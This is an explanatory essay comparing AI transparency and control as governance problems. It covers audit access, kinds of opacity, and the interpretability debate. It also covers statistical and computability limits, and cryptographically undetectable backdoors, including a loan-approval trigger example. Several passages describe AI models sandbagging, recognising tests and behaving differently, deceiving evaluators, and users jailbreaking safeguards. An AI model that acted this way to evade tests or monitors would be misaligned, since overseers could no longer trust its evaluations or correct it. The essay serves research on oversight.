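# AI transparency and AI control: two governance problems compared

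## What transparency and control mean for AI

Transparency and control are two aims that governments pursue when they regulate artificial intelligence. Transparency means that people can find out what an AI system does and why, and how the company behind it builds, tests and uses it. Control means that people can keep the system within set limits, correct it or stop it, and that public authorities can forbid, delay or change what the company does with it.

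Transparency and control require different things from an overseer. A regulator can order a company to switch a system off without knowing why it failed, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of overseeing AI. The regulator needs legal authority and someone to carry out the order. Knowing so little about the system, however, the regulator could not certify it as safe, because tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that there is none.

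In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether courts could use a program whose method it could not check. The program, COMPAS, is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, and its vendor treated the method as a trade secret. The court allowed sentencing courts to keep using COMPAS, but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from treating its score as decisive.

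COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and a reviewer with statistical training could follow it if the vendor opened its files. Opening the files of today's leading AI systems would achieve much less. Because of how training works, even their developers, who have every file, understand these systems poorly.

### Why a network's weights do not explain its behaviour

Most current general-purpose AI systems, the kind that write text and code or operate a computer, are *neural networks*. A network consists of layers of small processing units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes a new number on.

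Training sets the weights. A developer starts with arbitrary values and gives the network an example, such as the opening words of a sentence, then compares the network's output with the word that actually came next. An algorithm works out, for every weight, how much a small increase would raise or lower the error. This quantity is the *gradient*, and each weight then moves a little way in the direction that lowers the error:

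new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The process repeats over huge collections of text, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, describes the result as layers of learned features. In an image model, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these to pick out faces or objects, without any programmer having written those features in.

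When an ordinary program refuses a request, an engineer can look for the line of code that contains the rule. In a neural network, a refusal comes from the joint effect of a vast number of weights, most of which also contribute to many other outputs. The developer therefore has a complete numerical record of the system but no description of what it will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the technical obstacles to managing their risks. It also lists an "evaluation gap", meaning that the results of pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

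### What an examiner can get at

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends partly on the access its developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With *black-box access*, an examiner can only send inputs and read outputs. With *white-box access*, the examiner can also read the weights and the *activations* (the numbers that pass between neurons on a given input), compute gradients, and *fine-tune* the model (train it further). Many *grey-box* arrangements fall between these two; for instance, a developer might reveal only the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words. *Outside-the-box access* covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

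Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box tests can mislead. A model accepts so many inputs that the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can miss a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. The auditor also cannot tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter the company added. And a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, the auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and fine-tuning to bring out dormant harmful capabilities. Outside-the-box access lets the auditor trace a fault to a dataset or a design decision.

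*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) assesses black-box testing more favourably, as the minimum that any audit should include. Such testing produces evidence about the specific system under audit, works whatever the system's internal design, and uses queries that an auditor can easily repeat. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum need not be enough. But the paper also claims that black-box results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the system responds to an auditor as it would to a customer.

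If a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, its test results no longer assure evaluators that it will behave the same way in deployment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models distinguished tests from real deployment more often in the year after the report's January 2025 edition, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model that performs worse on a test than it can is said to be *sandbagging*. Asking it more questions of the same kind will not help much in finding out what it can do.

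Developers have a commercial reason to resist giving auditors deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* acknowledges that the more an auditor can see, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model through an interface but prevents them from copying its weights.

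### Four problems

Finding out about a model is a different task from finding out about the company that made it, and controlling a model is different from controlling the company. The table gives an example of each. Rost discusses the British and American agencies, and the other two examples come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| | The model | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, when developers agree to give it access. | In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. |
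| **Control** | Developers put layers of safeguards around a model to block harmful outputs, though users can sometimes get past them by rephrasing a request or splitting it up. | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order recalls of AI medical devices and withdraw permission to sell them. |

Success in one cell does not bring success in the others. The UK institute may learn a good deal about a model, but it has no power to require changes or block a release, and Rost gives it his lowest rating for the ability to correct what it oversees. *Open-weight models* are an even clearer case. Anyone can download their weights, so every researcher has white-box access, but nobody can recall the copies. With COMPAS, by contrast, the court could restrict the program's use but could not inspect it.

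The phrase "control problem" has an older and more demanding meaning. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated it as a version of the employer's problem of getting an employee to do what the employer wants. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book, developers cannot rely on observing an advanced AI's behaviour and must either limit what it can do or shape what it aims at. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the task as "retaining power, forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves". Regulators mostly have the narrower aim of being able to limit, correct and stop particular existing systems.

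### Disclosure, explanation, interpretability and audit

People who call for transparency may be asking for different things. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to screen loan applications. The developer might publish what data it used for training and what error rates it found, which is *disclosure*. The bank might tell a rejected applicant that her income was too low. This is an *explanation*, an account of why a model gave a particular output or behaves as it does in general. A researcher might look inside the network and find activations that track the applicant's postcode. This is *interpretability*, research that describes a model's internal computation in terms people understand. An outside firm might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, check whether the decisions break a rule against discrimination, and report the result to a regulator. This is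 an *audit*, which examines a model or a developer against stated criteria and reports the findings to someone else.

Having one of these does not guarantee having another. In the example, the bank could sincerely give a plausible explanation that was wrong, if the decision depended mostly on the postcode. For this reason the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a report that Casper and colleagues cite, asks that an explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output. The audit could establish that the network treats women worse without showing why. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, describe such audits as a way to learn about a system's effects while the system itself stays opaque. They also find that researchers do not agree on what counts as interpretability or explainability, or on how to measure success at either, which makes it difficult for legislators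 to require them.

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) group forms of AI transparency by stage. Before training, a developer can be open about data, computing resources and labour. For the model itself, openness can mean downloadable weights, interpretability research or explanations. After release, it includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI and reporting on the AI's effects on society.

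Aula and Erkkilä trace the political ideal of transparency to the Enlightenment idea that citizens should be able to scrutinise those who rule them, with a Swedish law of 1766 on access to government documents as an early landmark. The usual purpose was accountability, but they caution that transparency does not produce accountability by itself. Knowing about a harm may be of little use if no law covers it, or if the people affected lack the skill and money to press their case. Rost borrows a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which accountability requires that an overseer can observe conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose consequences. The overseer needs transparency to observe conduct, but also needs control over the developer to impose consequences.

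### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms, because she thought each needs its own remedy. The first is secrecy, when a company or state conceals how a system works. The second is lack of expertise. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it does not help them understand the system. The third is machine learning at scale, which produces systems that even an expert with full access struggles to follow. COMPAS was opaque because of secrecy, but a large neural network can be opaque for all three reasons.

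Rost applies Burrell's approach to the institutions that oversee AI and identifies six forms of opacity. *Proprietary opacity* is the same as Burrell's secrecy, and forced disclosure removes it. *Complexity opacity* arises when there is too much to review. The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices. Its staff could assess any one of them, but the agency has lost about 15 per cent of its workforce and submissions keep growing. It can set priorities, but lower-priority items go unexamined. *Regulatory opacity* lies in the rules rather than in the machine. A legislature demands "fairness", and a technical standards body turns the word into an engineering specification with far less public debate than the law received.

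*Epistemic opacity* means that nobody has a suitable method of verification. Rost illustrates this with nuclear inspection, which people often propose as a model for AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but there is nothing comparable to count in an AI model's capabilities. *Adversarial opacity* arises when a system detects that it is being evaluated and changes its outputs in response. In *self-referential opacity*, the company under oversight writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results. For example, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its safety policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers said weakened it, no external body could object or demand a justification.

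Rost draws the line between the first four forms and the last two. He argues that disclosure restores oversight when the governed system is passive, but not when the system adapts to examination or its maker runs the oversight. From this he derives the testable prediction that a very capable system that does not adapt, such as a protein-folding program, should remain governable through disclosure, while a less capable one that responds strategically should not.

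The division between these kinds of opacity is not clear-cut. Rost puts epistemic opacity on the side where better arrangements can restore oversight, yet his own table of remedies lists disclosure as insufficient for it. Disclosure can evidently fail even for a passive system if no one knows how to verify what the system can do. Self-referential opacity, on the other hand, has a familiar remedy, which is for a legislature to create an outside overseer. The problem there is a lack of control over the developer as much as a lack of information. Adversarial opacity is the hardest of the six, but white-box access could still help, because a model's outputs may change during a test while its weights do not change when someone reads them. Examiners would need to make sense of what they find, however. Rost doubts that they can at present, and only experiments can settle how far he is right.

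His evidence also has limits, which he acknowledges. He rated six arrangements against six criteria from political theory: sentencing software, the FDA's device rules, the European Union's AI Act, nuclear inspection (as an analogy), the UK institute and the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. Powers of correction and institutional resilience seemed to depend mostly on how well the institution was designed. Public justification, and the ability of affected people to contest decisions, were more consistently under strain. His explanation is that an overseer can correct a system without following its reasoning, but must follow it to justify or contest a decision. If so, transparency would be harder to solve than control.

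But Rost devised the framework, was the only rater, and covered only six cases. The most important limitation is that the most capable systems in his sample also have some of the weakest institutions. The FDA, which has been regulating since 1906, shows strain on one of the six criteria, while the voluntary commitments, which date from 2023, show strain on all six. Ranking the cases by the age of the institution would fit the ratings about as well as ranking them by the capability of the AI. Rost therefore presents his findings as hypotheses.

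Which problem is harder is still an open question, and the answer may be different for models than for companies. A law can require a company to publish its safety plans, but it cannot make the inner workings of a neural network understandable.

The difficulty of transparency also depends on who needs it. Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people and found that 28 per cent of end-users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of people who build AI products and 49 per cent of policymakers. The groups were uneven in size (250, 94 and 56), and the question measured satisfaction, not understanding. Still, an applicant who has only a rejection letter plainly faces a harder task than an engineer who can inspect the model's internals.

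Progress on one problem may help with the other. A developer who knows how a fault arises may be able to repair it, and legal power over a company may allow an auditor to inspect it. But progress on one can also make the other worse. A developer who learns the test questions can train a model to pass them, and one who publishes a model's weights for everyone to inspect can never take them back.

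## Arguments about whether control requires understanding

Researchers disagree about whether people can control an AI system that they do not understand. If control requires understanding, then control is at least as hard as understanding, because nobody could control a system without first understanding it. If it does not, governments may be able to keep AI systems within limits long before anyone can explain how they work.

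### Understanding first

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traces many of the risks of AI to developers, including his own company, not understanding how their models work. Training may give a model tendencies that nobody intended, such as deceiving people or seeking power. Testers cannot rule out deception by watching how the model behaves, because a deceptive model would behave well while they watched. Amodei compares this to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable.

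Amodei makes a similar argument about misuse. Developers try to stop models from giving dangerous help, but users find *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give it anyway. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it. He suggests that if they could see the model's internals clearly, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

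His optimism about getting such a view comes from recent progress in interpretability. Most single neurons respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, because a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons. Anthropic's researchers, in parallel with others, used a technique called a *sparse autoencoder* to find combinations of neurons that each respond to one recognisable concept. They call these combinations *features*, and found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They could also turn a feature up or down. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Understanding the features gave the researchers this control, because they knew which values to change.

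Amodei wants these methods to mature into something like a medical scan. A developer would scan a model, retrain it to remove any fault, and scan it again. He bet that such scans would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. He does not want governments to require scans yet, because it is unclear what a law should specify. He wants them to make companies disclose their safety practices instead, which would make the developer more transparent but not the model.

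A more cautious policy is to avoid opaque models where the stakes are high, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends. Rich Caruana and colleagues found a good reason to do so when they compared models that estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home might have sent away some of the patients who most needed care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that people could read, so that they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

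That option is open to someone building a risk score from a list of facts about a patient. It is not open to someone building a chatbot, since chatbots depend on deep neural networks. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulators therefore cannot test these systems as they test cars and drugs. Regulators crash a car at a few set speeds and draw conclusions about many others. Newton's second law justifies the step:

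force = mass × acceleration

Nobody has a theory of neural networks comparable to the theories behind crash tests and drug trials. A slower crash involves less deceleration and therefore less force, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. The designers of a drug trial choose patients by weight and other traits because biological theory indicates which traits matter.

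Stanovsky and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a regulator testing a talking toy with a set of safe and dangerous requests. The toy refuses all the dangerous ones, but every one of them contains the word "help", and the toy has learned to refuse on that word alone. It passes the test, then later tells a child how to build a bomb because the child's request doesn't include the word. Researchers have found real models using similar shortcuts, such as answering "yes" to every question that contained the phrase "Do you see a".

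Statistics can support some conclusions about a model without any theory of its mechanism, so Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that without a causal theory, regulators cannot be certain about a model "to any extent". If a tester draws *n* requests at random from those that users actually send, and the model fails on none of them, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on such requests is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 requests without a failure, that limit is one in a thousand, which still allows up to a thousand failures in a toy that answers a million requests. The guarantee no longer holds if users begin to ask for different things or, as Stanovsky and colleagues point out, if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes.

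Their own policy proposal would limit what companies may do with a model even if nobody understands how it works. For dangerous uses, such as medical devices and border control, they would ban autonomous AI and require a person to oversee every decision. For tolerable risks, they would require warning labels like those on cigarettes. The first rule depends on the overseer paying attention, and they worry that overseers will approve decisions without checking them.

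Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replies to arguments like Amodei's in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he now thinks that its advocates judge outward tests strictly and their own methods leniently. Interpretability may turn up evidence of deception, but to clear a model, a researcher has to prove that there is no deception anywhere in it, and Nanda asks how much of the model one would have to understand to be sure. Amodei's own figures show that researchers are far from understanding a whole model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would be at most about 3 per cent of them.

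Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch what other methods miss. If behavioural tests and inspection of a model's internals each miss one deceptive model in ten, and their misses are independent, the two together would miss only one in a hundred. That would be a large gain, though still short of the 99.9 per cent that Nanda tentatively offers as a meaning of "highly reliable".

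Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious form of interpretability is "probably dead". In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now favoured work that it could check on existing ones. He cited Anthropic's research on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. This is one researcher's judgement, although he helped to found the field and had reason to hope for the opposite. Amodei's deadlines have not yet passed.

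### Control without understanding

Nanda doubts that full understanding is achievable, and other writers think that people can often do without it. David Weinberger (2018), in *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, warned that demanding explanations could deprive society of the benefits of machine learning. According to Quartz's summary, he held that these models succeed because they use more variables than a person can follow, and that simplifying them enough for people to understand would defeat the purpose. He proposed that society regulate what a system is optimised for. For example, the public can decide whether self-driving cars should put safety before speed, then check the accident figures, without anyone explaining why a car made a particular turn.

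This approach could have caught the problem with the pneumonia model. The network's predictions about asthma patients were correct for patients who received the usual intensive care. The danger was in using a forecast of deaths under existing treatment to judge who needed treatment. A reviewer could have discovered this without reading any weights by asking what the network had learned to predict, but would have had to think of the question. Caruana's team noticed the problem because one result looked odd to people who knew medicine.

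In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), Weinberger adds that an explanation is a tool and needs to be only accurate enough for the task at hand. Eric Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) recalls a precedent that the philosopher Paul Humphreys noticed about thirty years ago. Physicists relied on some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result by repeated random sampling, even though these were also too complex to follow in practice.

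Medicine offers many more precedents. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have treated mood disorders with lithium for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Theories of how a treatment should work have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work. This evidence suggests that careful trials protect patients better than explanations of how treatments work.

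The history of thalidomide fits the same pattern. Stanovsky and colleagues cite the drug, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, to show the harm done by releasing a product without proper scientific tests. The FDA then required stricter trials and proof that drugs were safe and effective. As Stanovsky and colleagues describe them, these reforms did not require manufacturers to explain how their drugs worked.

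The comparison with drugs has limits. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. Trial designers hide which patients are getting the real drug because patients and doctors may react to knowing, but the drug itself cannot react to being tested. An AI model with evaluation awareness may react, and then a larger trial only measures its test behaviour more precisely. Misuse also differs, because people who want to misuse a chatbot try thousands of prompts, whereas patients do not search through thousands of variants of a pill for a poisonous one.

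The analogy therefore holds best for narrow systems and least well for the general-purpose models that worry Amodei. A network that only sorts retinal images into healthy and diseased has no evident way of detecting that it is in a trial, and a hospital can validate it much as it would a drug.

In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball suggests that full understanding may never come. He compares neural networks to markets and biological evolution, which produce order without a designer. Drawing on the scientist Stephen Wolfram, he suggests that networks may be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. If so, developers may never be able to turn the complete numerical record they already have into an explanation that a person could follow. Ball expects engineers to make AI fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, but advises lawmakers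 not to demand perfect explanations.

Ball presents this as a suspicion, and it may also count against outward control. If there is no shortcut to predicting a network's behaviour, a regulator cannot infer from the cases tested how it will behave in the rest, which is what Stanovsky and colleagues fear. Ball could answer that a system can be unpredictable in detail but regular on average, as a gas is, though averages do not help much if a single failure could be catastrophic.

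Researchers in *AI control* look for ways to get useful work from a model while preventing serious harm, even if the model is deceptive. A commenter on Nanda's essay says that this research relies mostly on facts about what a model cannot do. For example, a company might block a model's access to systems that it lacks the skill to break into, without needing to know the model's goals.

Developers still need to know what a model can do, and a sandbagging model could hide that too. Nanda lists methods that might expose such a model without examining its internals. Testers could set traps that tempt it to misbehave, question many copies separately and compare their answers, or edit its written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it. If methods like these work, control will require some knowledge of what a model might do, but much less of how it works.

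### Opacity as a choice

Some scholars think the dispute focuses too much on the machine. Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people built it for some purpose and decided it was good enough to use. A regulator can ask for the grounds of that decision, including who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and how they know the system meets its requirements in practice. Responsible organisations keep records of the answers. In Kroll's view, a company that puts an inadequately tested system to serious use commits malpractice, however complex it says the system is.

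Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model learns that well-dressed applicants tend to repay. The correlation may be strong, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could exploit the rule by dressing up. He expects anyone reviewing the model properly to reject it. They would examine the inputs and the evidence that they suit the purpose, but would not need an explanation of each decision.

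A recent American case supports much of this. Ignacio Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026) describes nH Predict, a tool that the health insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a support tool, but the news outlet STAT found that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of its predictions. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it introduced the tool. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed.

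Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may have been lower than nine in ten. But the figures were alarming enough to justify an inquiry, and the company had them all along. For years it resisted disclosing how the tool worked. Then, in March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over policies, training materials, staff performance records and documents about its internal AI review board, but did not require it to publish the code.

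Cofone also answers two common excuses for secrecy. Vendors warn that people will game a system if they know its criteria. This can happen only if people can easily change the relevant facts without really improving their position. A borrower who starts paying bills on time to raise a credit score, for example, has become a better borrower. Vendors also cite trade secrets, but publishing an error rate or a count of approvals and refusals does not reveal any code. Cofone would release such figures widely and reserve more sensitive material for regulators and for auditors bound to confidentiality.

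Both writers' arguments are strongest for systems with one definite purpose. A credit model should predict repayment, and a reviewer can compare its record with that aim. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable specification, because its developer cannot list the right answer to every request. Its design records show what the developer intended and tested, but Amodei worries about behaviour that nobody intended or thought to test. Kroll cites aircraft as complex systems with strong safety guarantees, but aircraft engineers can rely on physics, and Stanovsky and colleagues deny that any such theory exists for neural networks.

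Cofone accepts that technical complexity is a real source of opacity, particularly in large language models. His closing claim that opacity is a problem of governance and not a fact about technology is therefore too broad. It is much more convincing about companies than about models, because a court can order a company to produce its records. In the nH Predict case, those records were what patients and regulators lacked.

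### Reasons that people can contest

Even perfect control over an AI system would not satisfy people's demand to know why it made a decision about them. A welfare agency might use a system that makes no more mistakes than a careful official and that the government can correct or switch off at any time. A claimant who loses her benefits may still want to know why, and may feel wronged if nobody can tell her. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that this is also a practical problem, because people who do not understand a decision cannot meaningfully challenge it, and without their complaints the agency loses a warning that its system is failing.

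Courts have sometimes treated opacity as a legal wrong. *The contractual vacuum* describes how the District Court of The Hague ruled against a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud because its interference with people's private lives was not transparent or foreseeable enough. Unpredictable decisions may also make people less free. *Freedom under algorithms* argues that Uber and Lyft drivers cannot make meaningful choices about their work if they cannot foresee how the company's software will respond to them.

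Some philosophers object that we ask more of machines than of people. Judges, doctors and employers cannot report everything that went on in their brains during a decision, and the reasons they give afterwards may be incomplete. Kroll likewise remarks that we do not understand how humans make decisions. If we accept ordinary reasons from an official, it seems unfair to demand a full account of a machine's computation.

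The objection succeeds against that last demand, but a rejected claimant seldom makes it. She wants to know which facts counted against her, as she would if an official had made the decision. There are also reasons to treat people and AI systems differently. Walmsley (2020) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that a lawyer can cross-examine a witness, whereas courts have in some cases refused to let defendants question COMPAS. Stanovsky and colleagues add that the law governs people partly by threatening punishment, which cannot reform an AI system. A fault in a widely used model also recurs in every office that uses it, whereas a biased official affects only the cases he handles.

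A machine-generated explanation can also be plausible but false, like the bank's in the loan example. Kroll warns that people tend to trust computer output, and a claimant who trusted a false explanation would prepare the wrong appeal.

Walmsley suggests making a system's outputs *contestable* when nobody can explain its inner workings, so that people can still challenge its decisions. The appeals against nH Predict suggest that this can work, since most of the patients who appealed are said to have won while the company was still keeping the tool's workings to itself. But hardly anyone appealed, which shows the main weakness of this approach.

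*Transparency as design publicity* offers a different kind of justification, for the system as a whole. In John Rawls's political philosophy, an outcome can be fair because it comes from just institutions applied consistently. By analogy, an agency could publish its algorithm's goals and evidence that the algorithm meets them, and defend individual decisions as the consistent application of a justified rule. This would answer a citizen who asks whether the system is fair, but it would not answer a citizen who thinks the system used the wrong figure for her income.

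Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, like Aula and Erkkilä, stress that transparency does not guarantee accountability. Kroll observes that the authorities may fail to act on good audit data. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning that so many people contribute to a computer system that each can blame another, and that people are too ready to blame the computer.

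### What each position predicts

If Amodei is right, we should expect examiners who can read a model's internals to find faults that behavioral tests miss, and developers who retrain a model without finding the cause of a fault to often fail to remove it. It would be evidence against his view if safeguards worked for years on capable models that nobody could explain, especially if some of those models had tried to evade them.

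People who argue that AI can be controlled without being understood should expect that limiting a model's access and closely monitoring its behavior will prevent most serious harm, and that interpretability will add little. Their position would be hard to defend if models often passed their tests and then misbehaved in use, or if models escaped their limits in ways developers had not thought possible.

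If Kroll and Cofone are right, inquiries into harmful AI will keep finding warning signs in the company's own files, and laws that force companies to open those files should prevent harm without any advance in the science of neural networks. Their argument would not cover an incident in which a company tested thoroughly, disclosed everything, and was still surprised.

Whether people are owed reasons is a moral question that no experiment can settle, but evidence can show whether explanations from models and companies are true, and whether people who receive them win more appeals than people who receive none.

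## Mathematical results on detecting faults and removing them

Mathematicians have proved limits on what any examiner can find out about a program and on what anyone can do to make it safe. Most of these proofs concern idealised programs or very simple networks, so they only partly apply to today's models.

### What a run of clean tests proves

The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate after *n* clean tests, which holds with 95 per cent confidence, comes from a short calculation. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent requests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

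(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit of one in 1,000 still allows up to 10,000 failures a day in a model that handles ten million requests a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need about 30 million clean tests, and it would have to start counting again whenever it changed the model.

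The limit applies to the average request, so it is a poor guide to rare ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could build the model so that a small change to the last digits of the requested amount guarantees approval, and then sell the trick to applicants. If one ordinary application in a billion contained such an amount, the bank's 3,000 random tests would have about three chances in a million of including one. The tests would correctly measure the error rate for ordinary applicants but almost certainly miss the backdoor.

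The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model with evaluation awareness has one failure rate in tests and another in use, and the test results bound only the first.

A model can badly weaken the guarantee without recognising every test. If it recognises 99 per cent of 3,000 tests and behaves well in all of those, only about 30 tests provide evidence of its behaviour in use, so the limit rises from one in 1,000 to 3/30, or one in ten. The tester would not know this without an estimate of how often the model recognises a test. Researchers try to estimate that rate through experiments on sandbagging models.

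### Why no method works for every program

An examiner who reads a program instead of running it faces a different limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

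The theorem concerns behaviour, so it rules out a universal way of checking that a login program accepts only one password. A second, secret password would be a simple backdoor. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) includes this password check in its list of undecidable problems. The theorem does not rule out checks on a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

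In a 2021 journal paper, Alfonseca's team proved a parallel result about control. They call a superintelligent machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that can tell harmful programs from harmless ones. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then does something harmful. This program does harm only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether it finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every calculation, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

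Both proofs concern procedures that must work for every possible program. Engineers avoid the problem by writing programs they can check. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They doubt it could help with a superintelligence, which they assume can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input.

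Existing language models do not fit that assumption well. A network of fixed size that reads and writes a limited amount of text always stops, so an examiner could in principle try every input. But a model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10 to the power of 4,699 possible inputs, far too many to check. This obstacle is the amount of computation required, which is unrelated to Turing's proof. An AI agent that can write and run its own programs with unlimited memory is closer to the machine in the theorem.

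Determining whether a program is harmful and containing it are both unsolvable in general, for the same reason. The two problems can differ in difficulty only in restricted cases.

### Backdoors that no examiner can find

Backdoors are the clearest restricted case. In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, a backdoor comes with a secret key, and anyone with the key can flip the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm's running time grows only moderately (technically, as a polynomial) with the size of the model.

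"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two theorems, one for each kind of access. The theorem for black-box access shows that a dishonest developer can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the backdoor's key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. The proof assumes, as most internet security does, that secure digital signatures exist.

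The theorem for white-box access is stronger but covers fewer models. It applies to two simple kinds of network, one built on a method called random Fourier features and the other with a single hidden layer. An examiner with all the weights and training data may still be unable to tell an altered network of either kind from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

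Even full white-box access therefore does not guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor. Undetectable backdoors also make it harder to certify that a model is robust to small changes in its input. For any training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor would mean that there is also a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, but that a key-holder can fool on every input.

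Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume it may contain a backdoor. The evidence for large language models is less settled. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that extended white-box backdoors to some language models, but judges the cryptographic tools used in that work far from practical. Its own backdoors are supposed to be undetectable to any algorithm, however long it runs, which would remove the need to assume that some problems are hard to solve.

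These theorems are about sabotage by someone who knows cryptography. Amodei worries mainly about tendencies that training produces without anyone intending them, and there is no evident reason why ordinary training would produce a fault hidden behind a cryptographic key. An accidental fault may still be very hard to find, but these proofs do not show that it must be.

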